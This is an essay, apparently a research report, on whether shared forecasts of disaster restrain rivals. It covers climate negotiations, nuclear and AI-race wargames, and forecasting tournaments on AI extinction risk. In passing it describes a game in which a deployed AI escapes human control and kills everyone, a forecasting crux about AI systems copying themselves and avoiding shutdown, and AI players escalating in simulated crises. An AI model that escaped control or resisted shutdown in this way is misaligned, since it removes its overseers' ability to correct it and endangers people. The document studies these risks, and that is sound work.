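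Martin Weitzman's criticism was that nobody can rule out very high warming, and that its probability may shrink more slowly than the harm grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loss of 10 has a 10% chance, a loss of 30 a 5% chance and a loss of 90 a 2.5% chance, and that the pattern continues. These outcomes add 1, 1.5 and 2.25 to the expected loss, and each worse one adds more, so the total has no limit. Weitzman proved in 2009 that this can happen in standard economic models, in which case the expected loss depends almost entirely on the worst outcomes.

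Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under narrow assumptions about the probabilities and how people value extreme losses. Weitzman's practical point didn't depend on infinite losses, though. He later suggested a damage function that stays close to the usual ones at low temperatures but in which 6°C of warming destroys half of output. The DICE curve, extended that far, gives a loss of about 12%. No modern economy has experienced such warming, so observations can't settle which estimate is closer.

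Because of this uncertainty, each rival can defend the inputs that suit it. A country that wants to do little about climate change can choose a high discount rate without denying the climate science. Forecasters of AI disasters have even less data for estimating a damage function.

### A summary that every government approves

The forecast governments share comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. Its authors, mostly unpaid scientists, review published research, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the lead authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects to any sentence. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the full report, and governments accept the full report's chapters without editing them.

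This procedure is an unusually good way to create common knowledge. Each delegation watches the others accept every sentence, so no government can easily claim later that it didn't know the findings or thought the others didn't. In 1995 governments approved a cautious statement that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. By 2021 they called human-caused warming unequivocal.

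Delegates also use the procedure to protect their positions in the negotiations. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have implied who should pay. Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also cut about three-quarters of his part of the summary. Governments could agree on the danger more easily than on who had caused it or how to share the work.

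A government's approval of a report doesn't prove that it believes the findings either. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but the American delegation stated that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the same report. The International AI Safety Report, which borrows the idea of an international expert panel, leaves the final wording to its authors rather than to governments.

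### An agreed goal and separate pledges

Governments first agreed on a temperature limit of 2°C in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The goal is collective, but each country chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that their experiments with uncertain thresholds explain why countries would agree on such a goal and then act as if blind to the risk.

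Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the latest figures from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), published in October 2026. Warming will now pass 1.5°C, at least temporarily. The most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The table shows the cuts this path requires, compared with 2025 emissions.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts needed | 18% | 45% |
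| Cuts if every country keeps its pledge | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Even if countries kept all their climate pledges, they would make no more than a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century and current policies to 2.8°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives similar figures and concludes that progress has stalled for five years.

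The record before that was better. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports that forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming when governments signed the Paris Agreement. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Cheaper solar and wind power and changes in forecasting methods explain some of the improvement, so the IPCC can't be credited with all of it.

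The forecast's influence is easy to trace in a few cases. A week after governments approved the 1.5°C report, British ministers cited it when they asked their official advisers whether the country's target was strict enough. In June 2019 Parliament raised the legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. But Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions, and it didn't wait for any rival to do the same.

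### The United States leaves

The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the country is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered the country out of the IPCC, the body that makes the shared forecast. The government sent no official delegation to the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey (ABC News, *What to know about COP31*, 2026). Visiting American politicians, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in the congressional elections, promised that the country would return to the agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026). The conference failed to agree on a proposed pact (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

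Before the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that it would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. The withdrawal may do more harm by changing what other countries expect of the United States. The country had already left the agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, so other governments now have to plan for American policy that can reverse with each election, even if most Americans' view of the science stays the same.

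Of the four conditions needed for a shared forecast to bring about restraint, the climate negotiations come closest to meeting the belief condition, at least among governments that remain in the Paris Agreement. Each of these governments can also see from the IPCC's meetings that the others have accepted the science on paper. Verification is reasonably good, since countries report their emissions and outsiders can check much of the total against fuel statistics and satellite measurements. The main obstacle is the payoff condition, because most of the benefit from any country's cuts goes to other countries, and the agreement does little to change that.

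### Showing the forecast to negotiators

Even the belief condition is harder to meet than the approved summaries suggest. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people from more than 100 countries at the Paris conference. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations, and the rest were other policymakers. Participants estimated the probabilities of various levels of warming by 2100, then saw forecasts from climate models and gave new estimates.

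The policymakers shifted their views less towards the forecasts than a group of European business students who had started with similar views. Seeing the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range made the policymakers less resistant, but made no difference to the students. The officials' experience may have given them firmer opinions. Whatever the reason, an experiment on students could overstate how far a forecast would change negotiators' views.

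### The World Climate role-play

The best direct test of how well a simulation persuades people is World Climate, a role-play in which participants negotiate a climate agreement. Six delegations represent the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each decides when its emissions will peak, how fast they will then fall, what it will do about forests, and how much money it will give to or ask from a climate fund. A facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a simplified climate model that runs in about a second, and everyone sees the resulting warming. *WORLD CLIMATE* (Sterman, Franck and colleagues, 2015) reports that negotiators and policymakers have used the same model.

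The first round of pledges always falls short of the 2°C goal, typically leading to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100. This often surprises participants, who expect the carbon dioxide in the air to fall once emissions do. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, in which the water keeps rising as long as more flows in than drains out. The delegations then negotiate again. Participants can also change the model's assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which gives them some of the control that governments had over RAINS.

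*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) covers 39 sessions with 2,042 participants in eight countries. Sessions lasted one and a half to three hours, and participants filled in surveys shortly before and after. The researchers could use both surveys from only 42% of participants. The table shows the average changes on scales from 0 to 1. The effect size is the change divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.3 small and 0.5 medium.

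| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Feels urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feels hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intends to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These changes are modest but consistent. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets started with less sense of urgency than those who favoured it, and gained at least as much. Scores rose from 0.61 to 0.72 among the third of participants who had least intended to act. Some of that rise would probably have happened without the game, because people who score unusually low on one survey tend to score closer to the average on the next.

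The most useful finding for forecasters is that gains in urgency or hope went along with a stronger intention to act, while gains in knowledge did not. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suspect that participants responded strongly because they saw the consequences of their own decisions instead of receiving a warning from someone else. A forecast that rivals explore together might therefore move them more than one they only read, though this study didn't compare the two.

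The study had no control group, so it can't show how much a lecture, or just answering the first survey, would have changed people's answers. Most participants were students or educators, and 56% had chosen to attend a session or a course on the subject. Those who had to attend for unrelated courses showed similar gains, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation. The surveys covered only what people intended to do, such as reducing their own emissions, talking to friends or becoming politically active, and nobody checked whether they did it.

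World Climate also leaves out most of what makes the real negotiations hard. A student who plays China can promise deep cuts without closing a coal mine, and the other delegations have no reason to fear that she will break her word after the session. The surveys measured what participants would do themselves, but not whether they had come to trust the other countries.

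## Wargames of nuclear war and of AI races

In a wargame, people play rival decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Unlike delegates in World Climate, who can only negotiate, they can also deceive, spy on and attack one another. Each team chooses its moves, an umpire works out the results, and the teams respond to the new situation. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. A tabletop exercise, in which a small group plays through a simplified crisis, takes a few hours.

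Such games could matter for restraint in two ways. They may forecast how people in the players' position would behave. They may also change the players, who might leave more afraid of the disaster or with a different idea of what their rival wants. A game need not be realistic to frighten its players, and a realistic one may not change their opinions. People usually read a written forecast, such as the AI 2027 scenario, alone, whereas players bring about the disaster through their own decisions and watch others do the same.

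Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, thinks wargames are most useful for finding problems that nobody had thought about. In remarks published by Macmillan, he explains that each team does roughly what it thinks the real actors would do, without perfect intelligence about the enemy, and an umpire rules out impossible moves.

### Restraint in Cold War games

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed political-military games in the 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), many of them had fled or lived through the Second World War and took nuclear war seriously. Their views still depended on whether they considered it possible, probable or almost inevitable. Players bring their own forecasts to a game, which makes it hard to tell what the game adds.

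Around 1961 Schelling designed several crisis games at the request of Walt Rostow, President Kennedy's deputy national security adviser. John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide who had taken part, said during the Cuban missile crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". His opinion that the games were realistic doesn't show that they changed how anyone handled the crisis.

The best evidence on how senior players behave comes from archival records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972, which Pauly (2018) studied in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* Officials and officers debated whether to use nuclear weapons, generally decided against it, and afterwards discussed why. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports how often each reason appears in the records.

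| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 | 5 |
| No military use for them | 9 | 1 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | 1 | 0 |

In one game, DETEX, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how bombing would deter further attacks.

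Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. He also points out that restraint means little if the scenario gave players no reason to use nuclear weapons, and the published descriptions are often too short to show whether it did. One game is described only as a "Poland crisis". If the scenario resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, nobody would expect a nuclear strike.

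Senior players were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. This gives some reason to hope that real leaders would do better than the students in the laboratory games. But the most common reason for restraint was that the enemy could retaliate. A developer that deploys an unsafe AI system faces the risk of an accident rather than retaliation, and a rival may cause the same accident even if the developer holds back.

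Players did not always show restraint. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes SCYLLA III-73, a game in which the American side used 54 nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion. A January 1974 memo drew the optimistic lesson that limited nuclear use could serve as a signal and avoid a wider war. Players can come away from a simulated nuclear war thinking that a real one would be manageable.

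### Proud Prophet

Nine years later, another American game reportedly led to the opposite conclusion. By then, US policy had moved towards preparing for a long nuclear war. According to *Protracted Nuclear War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, in March 1982 Weinberger signed classified guidance that embraced the idea, and in May Reagan approved a directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict".

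In June 1983 the Pentagon tested its plans in Proud Prophet, a wargame played in Washington. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part. Bracken, who was also there, later described the game in *The Second Nuclear Age*. By his account, the American side made limited nuclear strikes meant as a signal to stop, but the team playing the Soviet Union replied with a massive attack, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges.

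Bracken is also the main source for the claim that the game changed American policy. He argues that officials afterwards dropped several ideas, including early limited strikes, and talked less belligerently about nuclear war. The Pentagon has released only a heavily censored report on the game, so outsiders can't follow the players' reasoning. A document from the time that cites the game as a reason to abandon some part of the 1982 guidance would be strong evidence of influence, but none seems to be public. Officials also had other reasons to sound less warlike by the end of 1983, including large protests in Europe against new American missiles. Even if Bracken is right, the game could not help meet the second condition, belief about the rival, because it was secret and Soviet leaders could not know that their American counterparts had watched a limited nuclear war get out of control.

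### A game seen from the other side

Soviet intelligence did watch another exercise that year, Able Archer 83, in which NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise took place in November, and its scenario was a war that grew out of a confrontation between two blocs. A nervous Soviet observer could not be certain that it was only a game. The National Security Archive, which has published the exercise's official summary, argues that new features made it provocative enough to raise the risk of nuclear war by miscalculation.

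American intelligence agencies disagreed about how frightened the Soviet leaders had been. According to the National Security Archive (2013), Reagan looked at the evidence, concluded that perhaps they were "scared of us & think we are a threat", and wanted to explore this with them face to face. In this record from the time, a leader changed his mind about what his rival believed, which is better evidence than anyone has produced for Proud Prophet. But Reagan learned this from the reaction of real adversaries, not from a wargame in which Americans played the Soviets.

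Americans also played the Soviet side in Proud Prophet. Players in such a game can learn only what their colleagues think the enemy would do. A game between the actual rivals could correct those ideas, but there is little public record of adversaries playing one together, and no good evidence that one changed a government's policy. On AI, the nearest equivalent may be the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, in which American and Chinese experts discuss possible crises.

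Rival companies have at least taken part in the same tabletop exercise. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 senior executives from firms including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft spent half a day at the Pentagon in April 2026. The Army designed the exercise to speed up its own adoption of AI agents. The companies attended as suppliers to the same customer, and the exercise was not about slowing AI development.

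### How Intelligence Rising works

The longest record of games about an AI race comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed from 2018 onwards. It combines a prize for being first with a disaster that strikes everyone, which the laboratory experiments did not. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe the rules. Usually there are four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years and goes as follows:

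1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which.
2. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some of them secret afterwards.
3. A facilitator resolves all the moves together, using dice and each team's budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power.
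4. The facilitator describes the results, including harms from new AI products that the teams can then try to reduce.

The most advanced level of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a roll of the dice decides whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, three deployments in the same turn would end well only 51% of the time.

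After the teams in the game agree to a treaty, the facilitator can also ask each one in secret whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification.

### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. A race between the companies usually emerged. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important AI safety was, but often gave it a low priority in their own research until the last moment. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Measures of global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

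Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When the facilitator then secretly asked who would comply, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually chose to cheat. Good endings almost always required coordination between teams that had strong incentives to compete.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to delay. No team ever delayed because of immediate safety concerns, although many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. These players had accepted the forecast of disaster and seen others accept it, but they deployed the AI anyway.

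It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a real company. In the game, deploying lets a team find out what happens instead of ending a long afternoon with an inconclusive story, and nobody dies if the dice come up badly. But the players also gave up nothing by being careful, since they had no shareholders or employees to complain.

Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached human-level AI, and this often prevented catastrophe. The facilitators concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic. Still, the contrast between these early pauses and the last turn fits the formal models. Tan's model, in which each side assumes its rival will deploy anyway, describes the last turn well, and Fudenberg and Koh found that firms already far beyond the safety threshold keep racing.

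The attacks on leading teams led the facilitators to think that a good outcome often requires the two states to guarantee each other's autonomy and values in advance, so that the loser of the race would not have to fear for its survival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a guarantee lowers "enmity", which measures how close a rival's success comes to being as bad as a disaster. The teams would then have less reason to cut safety even if their estimate of the danger stayed the same. The guarantee would need verification, because a state that reached advanced AI first could break its word.

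TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team began by blocking all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. In the game's 2027 turn, human-level AI was within reach, and no team spent anything on safety research. One team then deployed a system it wasn't sure was safe, and the system escaped human control and killed everyone.

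### How much the rules decide

Some of these findings come partly from the designers' own assumptions. The table sets four of them beside the rules that make them likely.

| Finding | Rule or ruling that favours it |
|---|---|
| Companies move faster than governments can regulate | Companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the United States | Facilitators made the American team pass extra checks |
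| Elections disrupt American strategy | Every second turn, a dice roll can change the president |
| AI advances faster than players expect | Designers set a pace faster than their own median forecast |

These assumptions may be correct. The designers were surprised that their accelerated timetable matched real progress better than their own forecasts had. But in these cases the game illustrates the assumptions, and playing it 43 times adds no evidence for them. TIME makes the same point about the premise that powerful AI will come soon and is likely to be dangerous. Players' own decisions, such as cheating on a treaty or refusing to delay, are more informative about behaviour.

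The record of those decisions is also incomplete. The three facilitators helped create the game, umpired it, judged what it showed and wrote the report. They were supposed to fill in a form about what happened after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. A fourth colleague led them through a structured discussion of their memories, which probably reduced the influence of any one person but couldn't replace the missing notes.

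The players also weren't representative of the people who will make these decisions. Groups heard of the game by word of mouth. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be well informed about AI risk and worried about it, and four were for AI companies. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their background makes their moves better informed, but it leaves little room to measure whether playing made them more concerned.

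Most players came from Europe and the United States, and they were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The facilitators report that the Chinese team usually took safety at least as seriously as the American team and was more predictable. This behavior reflects how Westerners interested in AI safety imagine China, and may be weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act.

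The evidence that playing changes people is weaker still. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that players' opinions can shift a great deal. During a game, players' attention typically moved from privacy and disinformation towards catastrophe, and many left with more respect for how easily others can upset a plan. The facilitators describe these findings as impressions formed during and just after play, and mention a separate study with surveys and interviews. Players of World Climate were at least surveyed before and after the game.

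The game's clearest effect may have been on its facilitators. After years of play, they had become much more worried that fear of a rival's AI could start a war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. They describe themselves as committed to Western values, so this was a real change of opinion on a subject where national loyalty is strong. However, their views changed over dozens of games, and a minister is likely to play only one.

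### Games for officials and executives

Governments have begun to use similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told TIME that in 2022 he began a classified planning process in which officials in the White House Situation Room played out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. He wouldn't say how the exercises ended, but he said he had become more concerned about catastrophic AI failures during his time in office. Outsiders can't tell whether the exercises contributed to that concern.

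*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario from RAND's Day After AGI series, in which players act as a committee of the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. Whom the players blamed for the crisis influenced the international response they wanted. If two governments both suffer from an AI accident but each suspects the other of causing it, the shared warning could make them less willing to cooperate.

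*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a later game for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The game was based on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a forecast that many governments already share. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed it. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a crisis caused by AI. The project shows that a joint scientific report can supply the material for a game and that senior officials will play it. However, the three countries are allies, and each held its own session.

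*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have privately gamed out what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it runs such exercises to prepare and doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

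These companies seem to hold much the same forecast, and probably know that their rivals hold it. Yet in the planning Curi describes, they consider how fast Democrats in Congress would move against AI after a disaster, and which laws they would like politicians to turn to. If Curi's account is complete, the companies are preparing to survive a disaster but not to prevent one together. A company that thinks it can't stop its rivals could reasonably prepare this way.

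### When a game teaches players to race

A game about a shared danger can also make players more afraid of the other team. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players in this RAND game who believed the first country to develop AGI would gain a large advantage urged a more aggressive response. The game may not have given them that belief, but they had to act on it in a crisis, in a room where everyone represented the same government and nobody could respond on China's behalf.

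In the game between two developers described earlier, this lesson counteracts the forecast. If the loss from a disaster is 60, waiting makes sense when the chance that the rival also waits is above 69%. A developer that puts this chance at 75% will wait. If a wargame in which the other team cheats on a treaty lowers its estimate to 60%, it will deploy, even if the wargame also raises its estimate of the loss to 65, because the chance it needs falls only to 64%. Players of Intelligence Rising regularly see deception and theft of research secrets, so they could easily come to expect both a worse disaster and a less cooperative rival.

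The purpose of an exercise affects what players are likely to learn from it. In July 2026, members of Congress played a game about a war over Taiwan at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). CSIS's *Red Kraken*, which draws on a tabletop exercise about cyberattacks, recommends renewing the law on sharing information about cyber threats and extending grants for state and local defences. Those are sensible responses to an attack by a rival, but a player who has spent the day defending ports and power grids against China has had no occasion to consider an accident that would hurt both countries.

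Better defences don't necessarily speed up a race, and they might calm one by making a rival's lead less frightening. A scenario is more likely to speed up a race when the obvious response is to build more powerful AI sooner. Designers could reduce this risk by having players switch sides halfway through or by including an accident. Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, that he would like the Trump administration to play Intelligence Rising, in the hope that officials would see the need for some coordination. Without a test, he can't know whether the game would persuade them of that or make them more determined to win.

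### What a proper test would measure

A test would have to compare groups that differ in only one respect. Policy games already have a format for this, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "alternative conditions" game. The organisers change the circumstances and see whether decisions change. To test a shared forecast, organisers could randomly assign groups to three versions. Groups in the first would play a race in which an unsafe system ruins everyone. Groups in the second would play the same race, except that an unsafe system would ruin only its owner. Groups in the third would get the same information as those in the first, in a briefing of the same length, but would play no game. Several facilitators would run each version, and people who didn't know which version a group had been assigned would score its decisions.

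Players would answer the same questions before the game, right after it and some months later. The questions should cover each of the four conditions and allow for the possibility that the game makes matters worse.

| Condition | Question for each player | Answer that would suggest harm |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is a disaster if both sides race? | The risk rises only for the rival's system |
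| Belief about the rival | What would the rival's leaders say to the same question? | Players think the rival is less worried than before |
| Payoff | Would you hold back if the rival did? If it raced? | More players would race even against a rival that holds back |
| Verification | Which inspections would you accept in your own organisation? | Players accept fewer |

A player who becomes more afraid of the rival's system but not of their own learns to hurry, for the reason Tan's "saviour premium" describes. If researchers asked only a general question about concern over AI, they would count this as a success.

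Games among colleagues can't answer the second question. If people from two rival companies played together, researchers could compare what each side thought the other believed with what the other actually believed, and see whether the gap had narrowed. Players might still give answers meant to influence their rival, so researchers would need to keep the answers confidential.

Such a test would need many games, because players in the same game influence one another and researchers have to treat each group as a single result. Suppose the version with a shared disaster raised the share of groups that agree to pause from 40% to 60%. Researchers would need about 95 groups per version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Two versions would take more than four times as many games as Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed. A smaller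 study might detect changes in individual opinion, since each player's earlier answers provide a comparison.

AI players would be much cheaper than human ones. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play out a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers, Red and Blue. Researchers can repeat such games as often as they like and change one rule at a time, which would help them find flaws in a scenario before people play it. But nobody yet knows why AI players escalate, which is the question in the paper's title. Their moves also can't show what a frightened minister would do or whether playing changes a person.

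The most valuable measurement would be what the players' organisations did later, because survey answers would not show actual restraint. Researchers would compare companies that had sent executives with companies still waiting to play, checking whether the first group was more likely to have moved staff to safety research, postponed a training run or let inspectors in. The comparison would be rough because few firms would take part, and those firms would have to open their internal records to the researchers.

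## Attempts to agree on a forecast of AI catastrophe

A forecast can restrain rivals only if they believe it. People have tried to create a shared belief about AI catastrophe by signing statements, paying forecasters to debate, convening scientific panels and writing detailed scenarios. They have found it much easier to agree that the danger deserves attention than to agree on its size.

### Two warnings in 2023

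In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. To address the problem of trust, the institute asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but the heads of the leading labs did not.

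No major developer paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in a draft of the letter, not agreeing to a pause. OpenAI had begun work on GPT-5 by November. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman and his rivals Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, so each could see that the others had publicly acknowledged the danger.

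The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thought it was 50%. By the end of the year all three companies had released new models. They also promised the White House to test systems before release, and over the following year each published a policy on the safeguards that more dangerous systems would need, but each company decided for itself when its policy applied. The statement is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and the heads of these companies did not publicly endorse a slower pace until three years later.

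### A tournament for changing minds

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, tried to measure how much informed people disagree about existential risks, which signatures can't show. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Eighty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. They made forecasts alone, then argued in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

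The table gives median forecasts for events by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The expert forecasts for AI come from AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

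The two groups' forecasts differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other danger. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies and being on a team with a dozen mostly anonymous people. The experts may also have been unusually worried. About half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

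Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, estimated the probability of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this.

### Eight weeks of argument

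In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended them.

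For eight weeks the participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would become clear by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

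| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

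The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited events outside the study, where politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by most of the leading figures in AI, probably the one-sentence statement that the company heads had just signed.

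A forecast of extinction by 2100 combines how dangerous the technology is with how well people will respond. A warning can therefore lower the estimate of the danger it describes, if forecasters expect people to heed it. Rivals deciding whether to race need a different estimate, the chance of disaster if they both race, which is probably higher.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. In the terms of Aumann's theorem, they seem to have started from different prior beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and expected a more capable species to be just as dangerous to humans. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous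 things.

The two sides agreed almost exactly on the chance of powerful AI this century, but disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would still be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Similarly, DuPont supported limits on CFCs only after its own scientists were convinced.

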